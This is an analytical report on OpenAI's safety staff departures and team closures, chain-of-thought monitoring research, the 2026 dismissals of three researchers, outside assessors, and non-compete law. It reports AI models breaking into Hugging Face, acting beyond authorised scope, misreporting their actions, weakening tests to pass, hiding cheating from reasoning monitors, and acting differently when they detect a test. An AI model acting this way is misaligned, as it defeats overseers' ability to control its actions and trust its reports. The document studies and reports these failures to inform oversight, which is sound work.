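Leike resigned, citing a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about "the company's core priorities" (Fortune, 2024). He wrote that the team had spent its last months "struggling for compute", despite OpenAI's promise of computing power. Lawfare quoted this and concluded that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and that it would be fine if meeting their safety standard delayed a release (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders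 exit*, 2024).

Schulman, a co-founder who had helped write OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, left for Anthropic less than three months after taking over from Leike. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and do more hands-on research, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such work. His account is good evidence that not everyone left over the company's priorities, although a departing co-founder has reasons to avoid criticizing the company. He stayed at Anthropic for only about six months, then joined Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had run OpenAI's safety systems until November 2024, also joined Thinking Machines.

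OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied whether the company and the wider world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Brundage, who led the team, said he left because he expected to have more influence and more freedom to publish at a nonprofit. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes this explanation and adds that OpenAI had offered to support the work, but suggests that the company's plans to become a for-profit business affected the timing. Futurism reports that Brundage's departure led OpenAI to dissolve the team and prompted Rosie Campbell, a close colleague, to resign soon afterwards.

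Mission Alignment was a seven-person team meant to keep OpenAI's work on AGI true to its mission of benefiting humanity. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* cites a report by the technology newsletter Platformer that OpenAI had dissolved the team, and that Achiam said its research was "wrapping up". The team was mostly concerned with the company's purpose, so closing it probably ended little technical research. In this it differed from Superalignment, which developed ways to train and test models, though Gizmodo calls Mission Alignment an apparent successor to that team.

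Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. In July 2026 the company merged its safety and research teams under Glaese, who had led work on the Sparrow model at DeepMind. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

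OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Wired that the company was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Merging the safety and research teams could help, since safety staff who work with the people training a model may find problems earlier. But it could also leave fewer senior people who can object to a launch without worrying about a research deadline. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI had reorganised to weaken its safety checks. A few weeks later, however, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which the company denied.

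### How many safety researchers left in 2024

The best-known figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by August 2024, which would be a loss of about 47%.

Kokotajlo's estimate of a loss of about 14 people is plausible. Goldman names ten who had left, including Leike, Sutskever and Schulman, and Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former colleague, make twelve. The original 30 is harder to confirm because it depends on who is counted. Leike had once put Superalignment at about 20 people, so Kokotajlo must have included some from other teams. He was also describing a company he had left four months earlier and strongly disagreed with.

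The estimate covers people concerned with future, more capable systems. It leaves out many who worked on the safety of ChatGPT, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Two months later, Fortune (2024) made the broader claim that about half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. If OpenAI had another 50 people working on the safety of current models and none of them left, the same fourteen departures would be a loss of 18% of its safety staff.

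OpenAI's spokesperson did not give a different count. The company told Goldman it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and would keep talking to governments and civil society.

Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated, and suspected that people were "individually giving up". But he said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. A team's closure is therefore weak evidence that its research stopped, and tracking where its researchers went is a better way to find out.

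### Where the weak-to-strong authors went

Superalignment's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one and found that it partly could. All twelve authors were at OpenAI when they wrote it. Seven had left by the end of August 2024, less than nine months after the paper came out.

| Author | Latest affiliation found | Later work |
|---|---|---|
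| Jan Leike | Anthropic (2026) | Weak-to-strong generalisation and automated research |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Anthropic (2026) | Weak-to-strong generalisation and automated research |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic (2025) | Training models without the weak supervisor |
| Jeff Wu | Anthropic (2026) | Interpretability |
| Pavel Izmailov | Anthropic and New York University (2025) | Mainly reasoning, apparently |
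| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded (2025) | No published research found |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | His own investment fund (2025) | Essays on the future of AI, and investing |
| Bowen Baker | OpenAI (December 2025) | Monitoring models' written reasoning |
| Leo Gao | OpenAI (November 2025) | Interpretability |
| Manas Joglekar | OpenAI (December 2025) | Teaching models to follow written rules and admit breaking them |
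| Yining Chen | OpenAI (December 2024) | Training models to write solutions that weaker models can check |
| Adrien Ecoffet | Unclear | Unclear |

Three of the seven who left, Leike, Kirchner and Burns, continued the agenda at Anthropic. Wu also joined Anthropic but works on interpretability. OpenAI dismissed Izmailov and Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and The Information reported that it did so over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner has said that the document in question contained nothing sensitive.

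The four people who seem to have stayed at OpenAI all continued doing safety research. Chen's study with Leike and Kirchner is the closest to the original paper. Baker, Gao and Joglekar moved on to research that does not use the weak-to-strong method.

As far as the public record shows, this agenda moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI kept the code, the private data on ChatGPT preferences and at least three people who had helped run the experiments, so it could probably have continued the work. By contrast, when OpenAI lost its debate research earlier, the last people who knew the method well had left.

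The comparison cannot show that working at Anthropic made Leike, Kirchner and Burns continue the agenda. They may have gone there because they were the authors who most wanted to continue it. In that case, the people who stayed at OpenAI had other interests, and the agenda might have faded there even if OpenAI had not closed the team. One paper's author list is also a small sample.

### What OpenAI published after each closure

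The table lists the main examples of safety work that OpenAI published after it closed each team. Not all of this work came from that team's former members.

| Closure or merger | Later publications |
|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | Sparse autoencoders for GPT-4 and a model that criticises code (June 2024); solutions that weaker models can check and rule-based rewards (July 2024) |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Deliberative alignment (December 2024); monitoring of written reasoning (March 2025); a new Preparedness Framework (April 2025); tests of hidden misbehaviour with Apollo Research (September 2025); models with simpler circuits (November 2025); confessions (December 2025) |
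| Mission Alignment, February 2026 | *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) |
| Safety and research merge, July 2026 | Accounts of Astra's safeguards and alignment tests, and plans for safety cases (September 2026); outside assessments (November 2026) |

The burst of papers in June and July 2024 is poor evidence that Superalignment's work survived the team's closure, because the researchers had done most of that research before the team closed. Publications from December 2024 onwards are more informative.

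Training models to follow written rules is the clearest example of an agenda that continued. OpenAI's 2024 paper on rule-based rewards had ten authors, including Schulman, Weng, Heidecke, Achiam and Andrea Vallone. All five had left or were leaving by July 2026. But OpenAI had already developed the idea further in *Deliberative Alignment*, whose authors included Joglekar, Heidecke, Vallone, Jain and Glaese. It works as follows:

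1. A model receives a request together with OpenAI's safety rules, reasons about them in writing, and answers.
2. A second model, which can also see the rules, picks out the good examples.
3. Researchers train the first model on those examples without showing it the rules, so that it learns to recall them when they apply.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that the second model judges to follow the rules.

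In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used a version of this method to train models against covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the trained models were also more likely to identify the scenario as a test.

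The agenda of using models to criticise other models' work continued in a more commercial form. By December 2025 OpenAI was describing a code reviewer, available in its Codex coding tool, as a practical step towards scalable oversight. The reviewer's use in Codex gives researchers plenty of real examples to learn from, but engineers can mostly check this code themselves, whereas the Superalignment team had wanted to prepare for work that nobody could check.

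Gao and others continued OpenAI's interpretability work, and the company also took up newer subjects, such as "confessions". Joglekar and colleagues trained a model to write a report after each answer, admitting any instructions it had broken. The report was rewarded only for honesty, so confessing carried no penalty. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without admitting it in about 4.4% of cases.

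The work of AGI Readiness split up. Its economists joined OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, who in 2025 published a large study of how people use ChatGPT. Zoë Hitzig, who co-wrote the study, resigned in February 2026 over OpenAI's decision to show advertisements in ChatGPT, as Tech Brew reports. Brundage has since founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. OpenAI still publishes policy proposals, but it does not seem to have another team whose job is to judge whether OpenAI itself is ready for AGI.

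These closures ended less research than the headlines suggested. Work on current models passed to other teams and grew. The experiments on supervising much stronger models mostly moved to Anthropic, and independent assessment of OpenAI moved to outside organisations. Mission Alignment published too little research to tell whether anyone continued its work.

### New staff and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

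Counting only departures also leaves out the people who joined OpenAI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist from Harvard, arrived in early 2024 and worked on deliberative alignment and confessions. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI security, joined the board in August 2024. Dylan Scandinaro, formerly of Anthropic, became head of preparedness in 2026. These appointments brought experience, but they are not enough to establish how many researchers OpenAI gained or what those researchers were free to study.

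OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are stronger evidence, because they delayed its work and probably cost it money. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer while it set stricter requirements, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the slowdown may be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model's development because of cyber risks.

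In September, OpenAI reported that the resulting model, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credited changes throughout training, from how it chose the initial training text to how it graded answers in reinforcement learning, and published results from a new set of alignment tests.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had cancelled the model's October release. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Jain as saying that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than the previous one, including cases where it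 did not accurately disclose its actions.

These failures are subtle. A coding model might fix the bug it was given but also change an unrelated file without permission and leave that out of its report. To catch this, testers have to compare what the model was allowed to do, what it did and what it said afterwards. OpenAI's staff could do this two months after Heidecke left, and the company acted on the result. Jain had taken over as interim head in July, so the change of leader had not stopped the safety team from influencing a major release.

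However, withholding the model was easier than it might have been. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and after the Hugging Face break-in, releasing a more deceptive model would have been very hard to defend. The company's developer conference was due to begin the next day, but it had other products to announce. A better test of its safety staff would be withholding a model when a rival had just released a stronger one and the public was paying less attention.

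The episode is also better evidence about testing than about research. A company can become good at catching bad behaviour before release without learning much about why training produced it or how to supervise a model that can outwit its testers. OpenAI's Superalignment team was created to study how to supervise such models.

### David Robinson's resignation

Five days after OpenAI shelved the model, Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had resigned. He had led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an interview published on NPR's website a week after the essay, he repeated that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

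Robinson's essay criticized how OpenAI works and did not accuse colleagues of being careless or lazy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes its description of them as smart people who "try to make good choices". Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow more serious as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where several independent safeguards have to fail before a mistake causes a disaster.

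The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial answer to this, since OpenAI found the problem before release. But Robinson's main example, the attack on Hugging Face, involved an unreleased OpenAI model, so better tests before a launch would not have prevented it. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, and the stricter training rules it introduced in August address the kind of failure Robinson described.

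His argument has a weakness too. Engineers know fairly well how a reactor can fail, and regulators have decades of experience, but AI companies often discover what a model can do only by training and using it, so some trial and error is hard to avoid. Robinson seems to recognise this, as he also called for a new science of controlling autonomous AI systems and did not think new laws would be enough.

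The essay is unusually useful for judging the effect of departures because Robinson did not mainly blame them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he also wrote that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. High turnover could explain that, but so could the company's very rapid growth. If Robinson is right about the culture, replacing everyone who left with equally able people would not have fixed it.

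### Departures and priorities

Several signs of changed priorities at OpenAI came before the wave of resignations in 2024, so the resignations could not have caused them. In November 2023, after the board briefly dismissed Altman, three directors who were concerned about AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo told Goldman that this had "sealed the deal" for him. Leike's team was short of computing power before he resigned. Fortune's sources said that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety, and OpenAI launched that model a few days before Superalignment closed.

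The record of individual agendas fits the same explanation. Rule-based training did not suffer when its authors left, but weak-to-strong research stopped even though Baker, Gao and Joglekar were still there. If missing expertise were the main problem, the opposite should have happened. Rules that make a model refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones are immediately useful in a product, while weak-to-strong generalisation is mostly preparation for models that did not yet exist in 2024.

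But "priorities" could be scientific rather than commercial. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length in writing before answering. That reasoning gave safety researchers something new and promising to study, and Baker may have chosen it over weak-to-strong experiments for scientific reasons. OpenAI also continued interpretability research for years without much obvious revenue from it, so the company did not keep only commercially useful safety work.

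The departures hurt OpenAI's safety research. If Kokotajlo's figures are right and each of the 16 people who remained became 8% less productive, as scientists did after a star coauthor died, OpenAI would lose the equivalent of about 1.3 researchers on top of the 14 who left. Some of those 14 went to Anthropic, and OpenAI could replace some of the lost capacity by hiring.

Resignations can also change a company's priorities later. Researchers who care most about long-term risk are the most likely to argue for giving research on it more computing power, and to leave when they lose that argument. Each departure makes the next argument harder to win. Kokotajlo described something like this when he said that such people were becoming "increasingly marginalized", and warned those who remained about groupthink. Schulman's account of supportive leaders is evidence against this pattern, at least for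 the summer of 2024.

The most likely explanation is that a dispute over priorities caused both the closure of Superalignment and many of the early departures, and that the departures then made the closure hard to reverse. AGI Readiness looks different, since Brundage gave personal reasons for leaving and the team closed as a result. For the 2026 merger, OpenAI's explanation about faster releases is plausible but untested. Figures for how much computing power each safety team received before and after its leader left would help separate these causes, but OpenAI has not published them.

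## Chain-of-thought monitoring and the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Bowen Baker was one of the few people who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper and stayed at OpenAI, where he turned to monitoring what models write while they reason. In July 2025, researchers at rival companies, a government institute and several nonprofits set out an agenda for this work in a joint paper. Three of the people who started that paper later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them all around the beginning of October 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, and they say they were doing their jobs.

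### Why written reasoning helps supervisors

A coding model that has to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or weaken the tests. Someone who sees only the finished work has to spot the weakened test among hundreds of changed lines. But if the model first wrote that changing the test would be easier, a second model that reads this reasoning, called a chain-of-thought monitor, can flag the case for a person. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025). Their monitor caught 95% of the cheating they were looking for when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

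A model may write down a plan to cheat because companies usually reward these models only for their final answers, so the reasoning has to be useful but doesn't have to look good. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, add that on hard tasks a model must write things down. Information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, so a model with 80 layers can take only about 80 steps in a row before it produces a word. To take more, it must write an intermediate result and read it back, much as people use scratch paper for long division. Since the model learned from human text, it mostly writes these notes in ordinary language.

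Models often think out loud on easier tasks too. A monitor can use this reasoning, but the models don't have to write it out. The value of monitoring therefore depends on whether the worst harms need long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them do, especially those that require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They expect exceptions, particularly as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks.

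Training can make the reasoning less informative in several ways. If a company rewards only correct answers, nothing keeps the reasoning readable, and it may drift away from normal English as training increases. If a company grades the reasoning itself, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Grading only the final answers can have some of this effect too, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers. Some newer designs let a model reason in its internal numbers, so it might not need to write its reasoning down.

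When a company's monitor finds cheating, the obvious response is to train the model not to reason that way, but Baker and colleagues found that this can produce a model that still cheats and no longer mentions it.

### The joint paper of July 2025

The paper had 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, six at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Anthropic. The rest came from nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, from a university, and from other companies, including Meta and Amazon. Tomek Korbak, then at the UK institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo, were joint first authors. Baker, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic were senior authors. The other authors included Geoffrey Irving, Beth Barnes and Neel Nanda, whose careers overlap with the earlier cases. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who had both left OpenAI for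 other companies, endorsed the paper.

Korbak and colleagues asked companies to develop tests of monitorability, publish the results in the reports that accompany new models, and consider those results when deciding what to train and release. For instance, a company whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version. One that adopted a design without readable reasoning should at least explain why.

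They thought a company might reasonably grade a model's written reasoning if doing so made the model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. They also declined to recommend that companies show the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but embarrassment might push companies to train the reasoning to look safe, which would make it useless for monitoring.

The paper was more a research agenda than an agreement. It presented its authors' views, not their employers', and left open how monitorable a model has to be before a company can rely on monitoring. Still, two of the people who run research at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, had signed it.

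### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI published its own measurements in December 2025, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Melody Guan, Baker and others. They gave a monitor a model's reasoning and asked it to work out something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated or whether a hint had changed its answer. Their score was

monitorability = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

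A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 0, because it clears no honest work.

Most of the leading models tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did little or no harm to monitorability. The tests also showed that a company could sometimes replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability with better monitorability. This takes more computing power, so it is a safety measure that companies can choose to pay for.

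DeepMind researchers chose a different measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include Shah and Scott Emmons, both signatories of the joint paper. A language model rates the reasoning for legibility, meaning whether a person could follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. This takes little compute to run on any model.

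The joint paper expressed the hope that companies would converge on standard tests. The two measures are related, but nobody can convert OpenAI's 0.72 into a legibility rating, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. This could be the beginning of fragmentation, though a mild case, because both groups start from the same paper and either could run the other's test on its own models.

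The measurements from 2025 may also be out of date. According to the letter the three researchers published after their dismissal, monitorability dropped in OpenAI's Astra-class models, and Korbak worked on finding the cause. The letter gives no figures or cause for the drop. It quotes Pachocki calling chain-of-thought monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Anthropic's interpretability team has a similar worry about Claude Mythos 5.2.

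Training might reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewards models for reasoning that makes their behaviour easier to predict. This improved monitorability both in models that had lost some of it and in models that had not, but the gains may not survive further training or a model that tries to avoid detection. Such training also has a limit. A better monitor might help when the reasoning is hard to read, but no monitor can get useful information from reasoning that adds nothing to what the request already shows. Reasoning is more likely to add nothing in models that need fewer written steps.

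### Three researchers move to OpenAI

| Researcher | Before OpenAI | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic, then the UK AI Security Institute | Chain-of-thought monitorability, OpenAI's safety strategy, and technical contact with METR |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research, as a founding member | Alignment tests, monitorability, and commitments between companies to preserve it |
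| Jasmine Wang | The UK AI Security Institute, where she led a team | Co-leading the safety cases programme |

These details come from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the four-page letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October 2026. Wang had interned on OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and returned in 2025.

OpenAI did not need them to start research on monitorability, because Baker was already there and had published on it before the joint paper came out. As with Jan Leike's move in 2021, the company was hiring specialists for work it already wanted done. Wang may have brought more that was new to OpenAI, because the UK institute was working on safety cases before she left, but the company had its own reasons to want safety cases after the Hugging Face break-in.

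The three could draw on trust outside the company more easily than colleagues who had spent their careers at OpenAI, and much of their work there depended on that trust. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. Balesni was trying to get rival companies to commit to preserving monitorability.

Those commitments are a part of the agenda that no company can carry out alone. If a new design makes a model cheaper to run but leaves its reasoning unreadable, a company that refuses to use it may lose customers to one that does. If each company expects the others to adopt the design, all of them may do so even though they would all prefer not to. Pachocki has said that OpenAI wants to prevent such a race. To agree on limits, companies have to tell each other something about what their models can do, which is the sort of information they most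 want to protect.

### The dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said then that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a week later the company described a pattern of misconduct that included several violations by the three. OpenAI gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and reports its statement that its work requires a high degree of trust.

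The researchers give different explanations. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

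In the letter, they also deny being the source of a 1 September report in The Information about supposed new designs that would make models harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their work, because Balesni was trying to negotiate limits on such designs. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

Much of this is compatible with OpenAI's account. The letter does not deny that Korbak and Balesni shared information with outsiders. It says that their work required it, that Balesni removed sensitive details first and kept his managers informed, and that OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation while it was under way. OpenAI says the rules were clear. Neither side has published the messages or the rules that applied on the day, which would be needed to decide between the two accounts.

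OpenAI has ordinary reasons to be strict. A company can't protect its designs if each employee decides what an outsider may know, and an auditor who relies on a friendly contact may get selective information. But in an investigation with no precedent, a conscientious employee could overstep limits that nobody had yet defined. Dismissal is a severe response to that, unless OpenAI found something worse than the researchers describe.

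### Outside assessors at OpenAI

The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. On 12 September Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

OpenAI did not drop METR, which was one of the four outside assessors it named on 16 November. The table draws on OpenAI's plans, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes at length. It also draws on the announcements by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

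| Organisation | What it will assess | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether their reasoning would give this away | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
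| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with no payment from OpenAI |

Apollo's work at OpenAI will therefore cover one of the questions that Balesni studied there. Research on monitorability doesn't seem to have depended on the three people OpenAI dismissed. DeepMind and Apollo are both working on it, and OpenAI can build on its own tests. Balesni's negotiations with other companies are more fragile, because they relied on personal trust and on his standing to speak about OpenAI's plans.

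The assessors have much less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

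Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for assessments of this kind and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists at all, with credible partners, but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise.

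The restrictions fit the researchers' prediction, but the dismissals may not have caused them. On 22 September, before the dismissals, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, so the company was already setting conditions. It may also have tightened its rules because of whatever it thought the three had done, in which case the same belief would have led to both the dismissals and the restrictions.

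### Has OpenAI's safety staff become afraid to speak?

The researchers say the way OpenAI handled their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. This is plausible, since people notice when a colleague loses a job over something they also do. But the main evidence is the letter, and its writers have a stake in how people see their dismissal.

Outsiders could check whether OpenAI's safety researchers have become more cautious since the dismissals by counting the papers they write with people at other organisations. Papers take months, so a fall would barely show before 2027, and outsiders would have to compare it with the trend at Anthropic or DeepMind in case every company had become more secretive. A petition could show a change sooner. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about controlling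 the speed of AI development. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would support the claim that they have become more cautious, although some people don't sign simply because they aren't interested.

The assessors may have the best view. They could report how many employees agreed to talk, how many contacted them unprompted, and how often OpenAI declined a request to speak to someone. These counts would need careful interpretation, because a list of approved contacts reduces informal conversation whether or not anyone is afraid. The list also partly meets the letter's request that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations, since employees would know the limits even if many disagreed with them.

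### Joe Benton and what evaluators can carry

Joe Benton, another signatory of the 2025 paper, moved in the opposite direction. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and two weeks later announced a forthcoming move to METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. Benton thinks independent organisations that can check on the companies might change that. By Benton's account, the decision to leave had little to do with how Anthropic treated its staff.

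The case for such a move is strongest when a research question concerns several companies. Korbak could take his experience from Anthropic to OpenAI, but he gained access at OpenAI and lost it at Anthropic, and confidentiality rules limit what anyone in that position may share. An evaluator can work with both companies, as METR did when it published its investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in August and reported in November on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development.

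Evaluators can carry their tests, software and sense of what is normal between companies. Someone who has read thousands of transcripts from one company's models will notice sooner that another company's models reason unusually tersely. Evaluators can also apply one measure of monitorability everywhere, which would help with the mismatch between OpenAI's and DeepMind's scores. Benton points out that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust claims. If an evaluator published comparable results for each company, the companies might be able to act on the same evidence with less direct negotiation than Balesni was attempting.

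Evaluators generally can't pass one company's secrets to another, including some that would be useful for safety. If Apollo found that a training technique at OpenAI made reasoning much less informative, it might not be free to tell Anthropic, but it could still test for that problem the next time it worked with another company. Knowledge spreads slowly this way, but nobody has to change jobs or break a confidence.

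Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team, can request redactions, and decides whether to grant further access. People who move from a company to an evaluator, as Benton is doing, may later have to judge their former colleagues. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Evaluators can't fix the problems they find, because only the company's staff can change how it trains its models.

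The limits on publication matter most for monitorability. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read its raw reasoning, but may publish results only about released models. A company will usually see a new loss of monitorability first in a model it hasn't released. Transluce can give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but researchers at other companies couldn't learn about the loss from Transluce's report until the model was released.

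## Non-compete clauses, confidentiality and unpublished research

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Researchers who leave a lab on good terms still have to keep its secrets, and some must wait months before working for a rival.

### What a departing researcher may do

Suppose a researcher at Lab A has spent two years learning to detect deception from a model's internal activations, and Lab B offers her a job doing the same thing. Her contract and the law could restrict her in several ways:

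- A *non-compete clause* stops her from working for a competitor for a set time after she leaves.
- Under *garden leave*, Lab A pays her through a long notice period but gives her no work, and she can't start another job until it ends.
- A *confidentiality duty* lets her join Lab B but not tell it, for example, which of Lab A's unreleased models deceived their testers.
- *Trade-secret law* applies even without a contract. It protects information that is valuable because rivals don't have it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.
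- A *non-disparagement term* stops her from criticising Lab A, even if what she says is true.

A researcher who changes labs can always take her general skill with her, but it is hard to separate that skill from her former lab's secrets. Much of a good researcher's judgement consists of remembering which approaches failed, and American courts can treat that knowledge as a trade secret.

Companies like non-competes because, as Marx and Fleming point out in *Non-compete Agreements*, a company can easily find out where a former employee works, but not whether she is keeping its secrets. A non-compete also restricts her use of skills she had before she joined. Marx and Fleming quote a speech recognition engineer with a PhD and 20 years in the field, who estimated that the employer trying to keep her out of it had added about 2% to what she knew.

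### California and the United Kingdom

California voids any contract that leaves someone "restrained from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business", with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, and Jan Leike was able to resign from OpenAI and join Anthropic in the same month. Most other states enforce reasonable non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationally in 2024, but a Texas court set the ban aside.

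British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. This matters for AI safety because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. According to the law firm Blake Morgan, ministers proposed a three-month limit on non-competes in May 2023 but did not legislate before the 2024 election. The next government asked for views on a wider set of options in the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

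The table shows how the options Mondaq lists would apply to a researcher who earns £200,000 and has a 12-month clause. It uses a salary threshold of £125,140, which Global Workplace Insider (2025) reports as one suggestion.

| Option | Effect on the researcher's clause |
|---|---|
| Ban all non-competes | Void |
| Limit their length | Shortened to whatever limit the government chose |
| Ban them below the salary threshold | No change |
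| Ban them below the threshold and limit the rest to three months | Shortened to three months |

A ban for lower earners would therefore do little for senior AI researchers. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, argued for reform in February 2026, saying that economic growth depends partly on people being able to change jobs. The government does not seem to have changed the law since. Even a strict limit might not help much if it did not cover garden leave, as the 2023 plan would not have, because companies could set longer notice periods instead, though they would have to pay employees during them.

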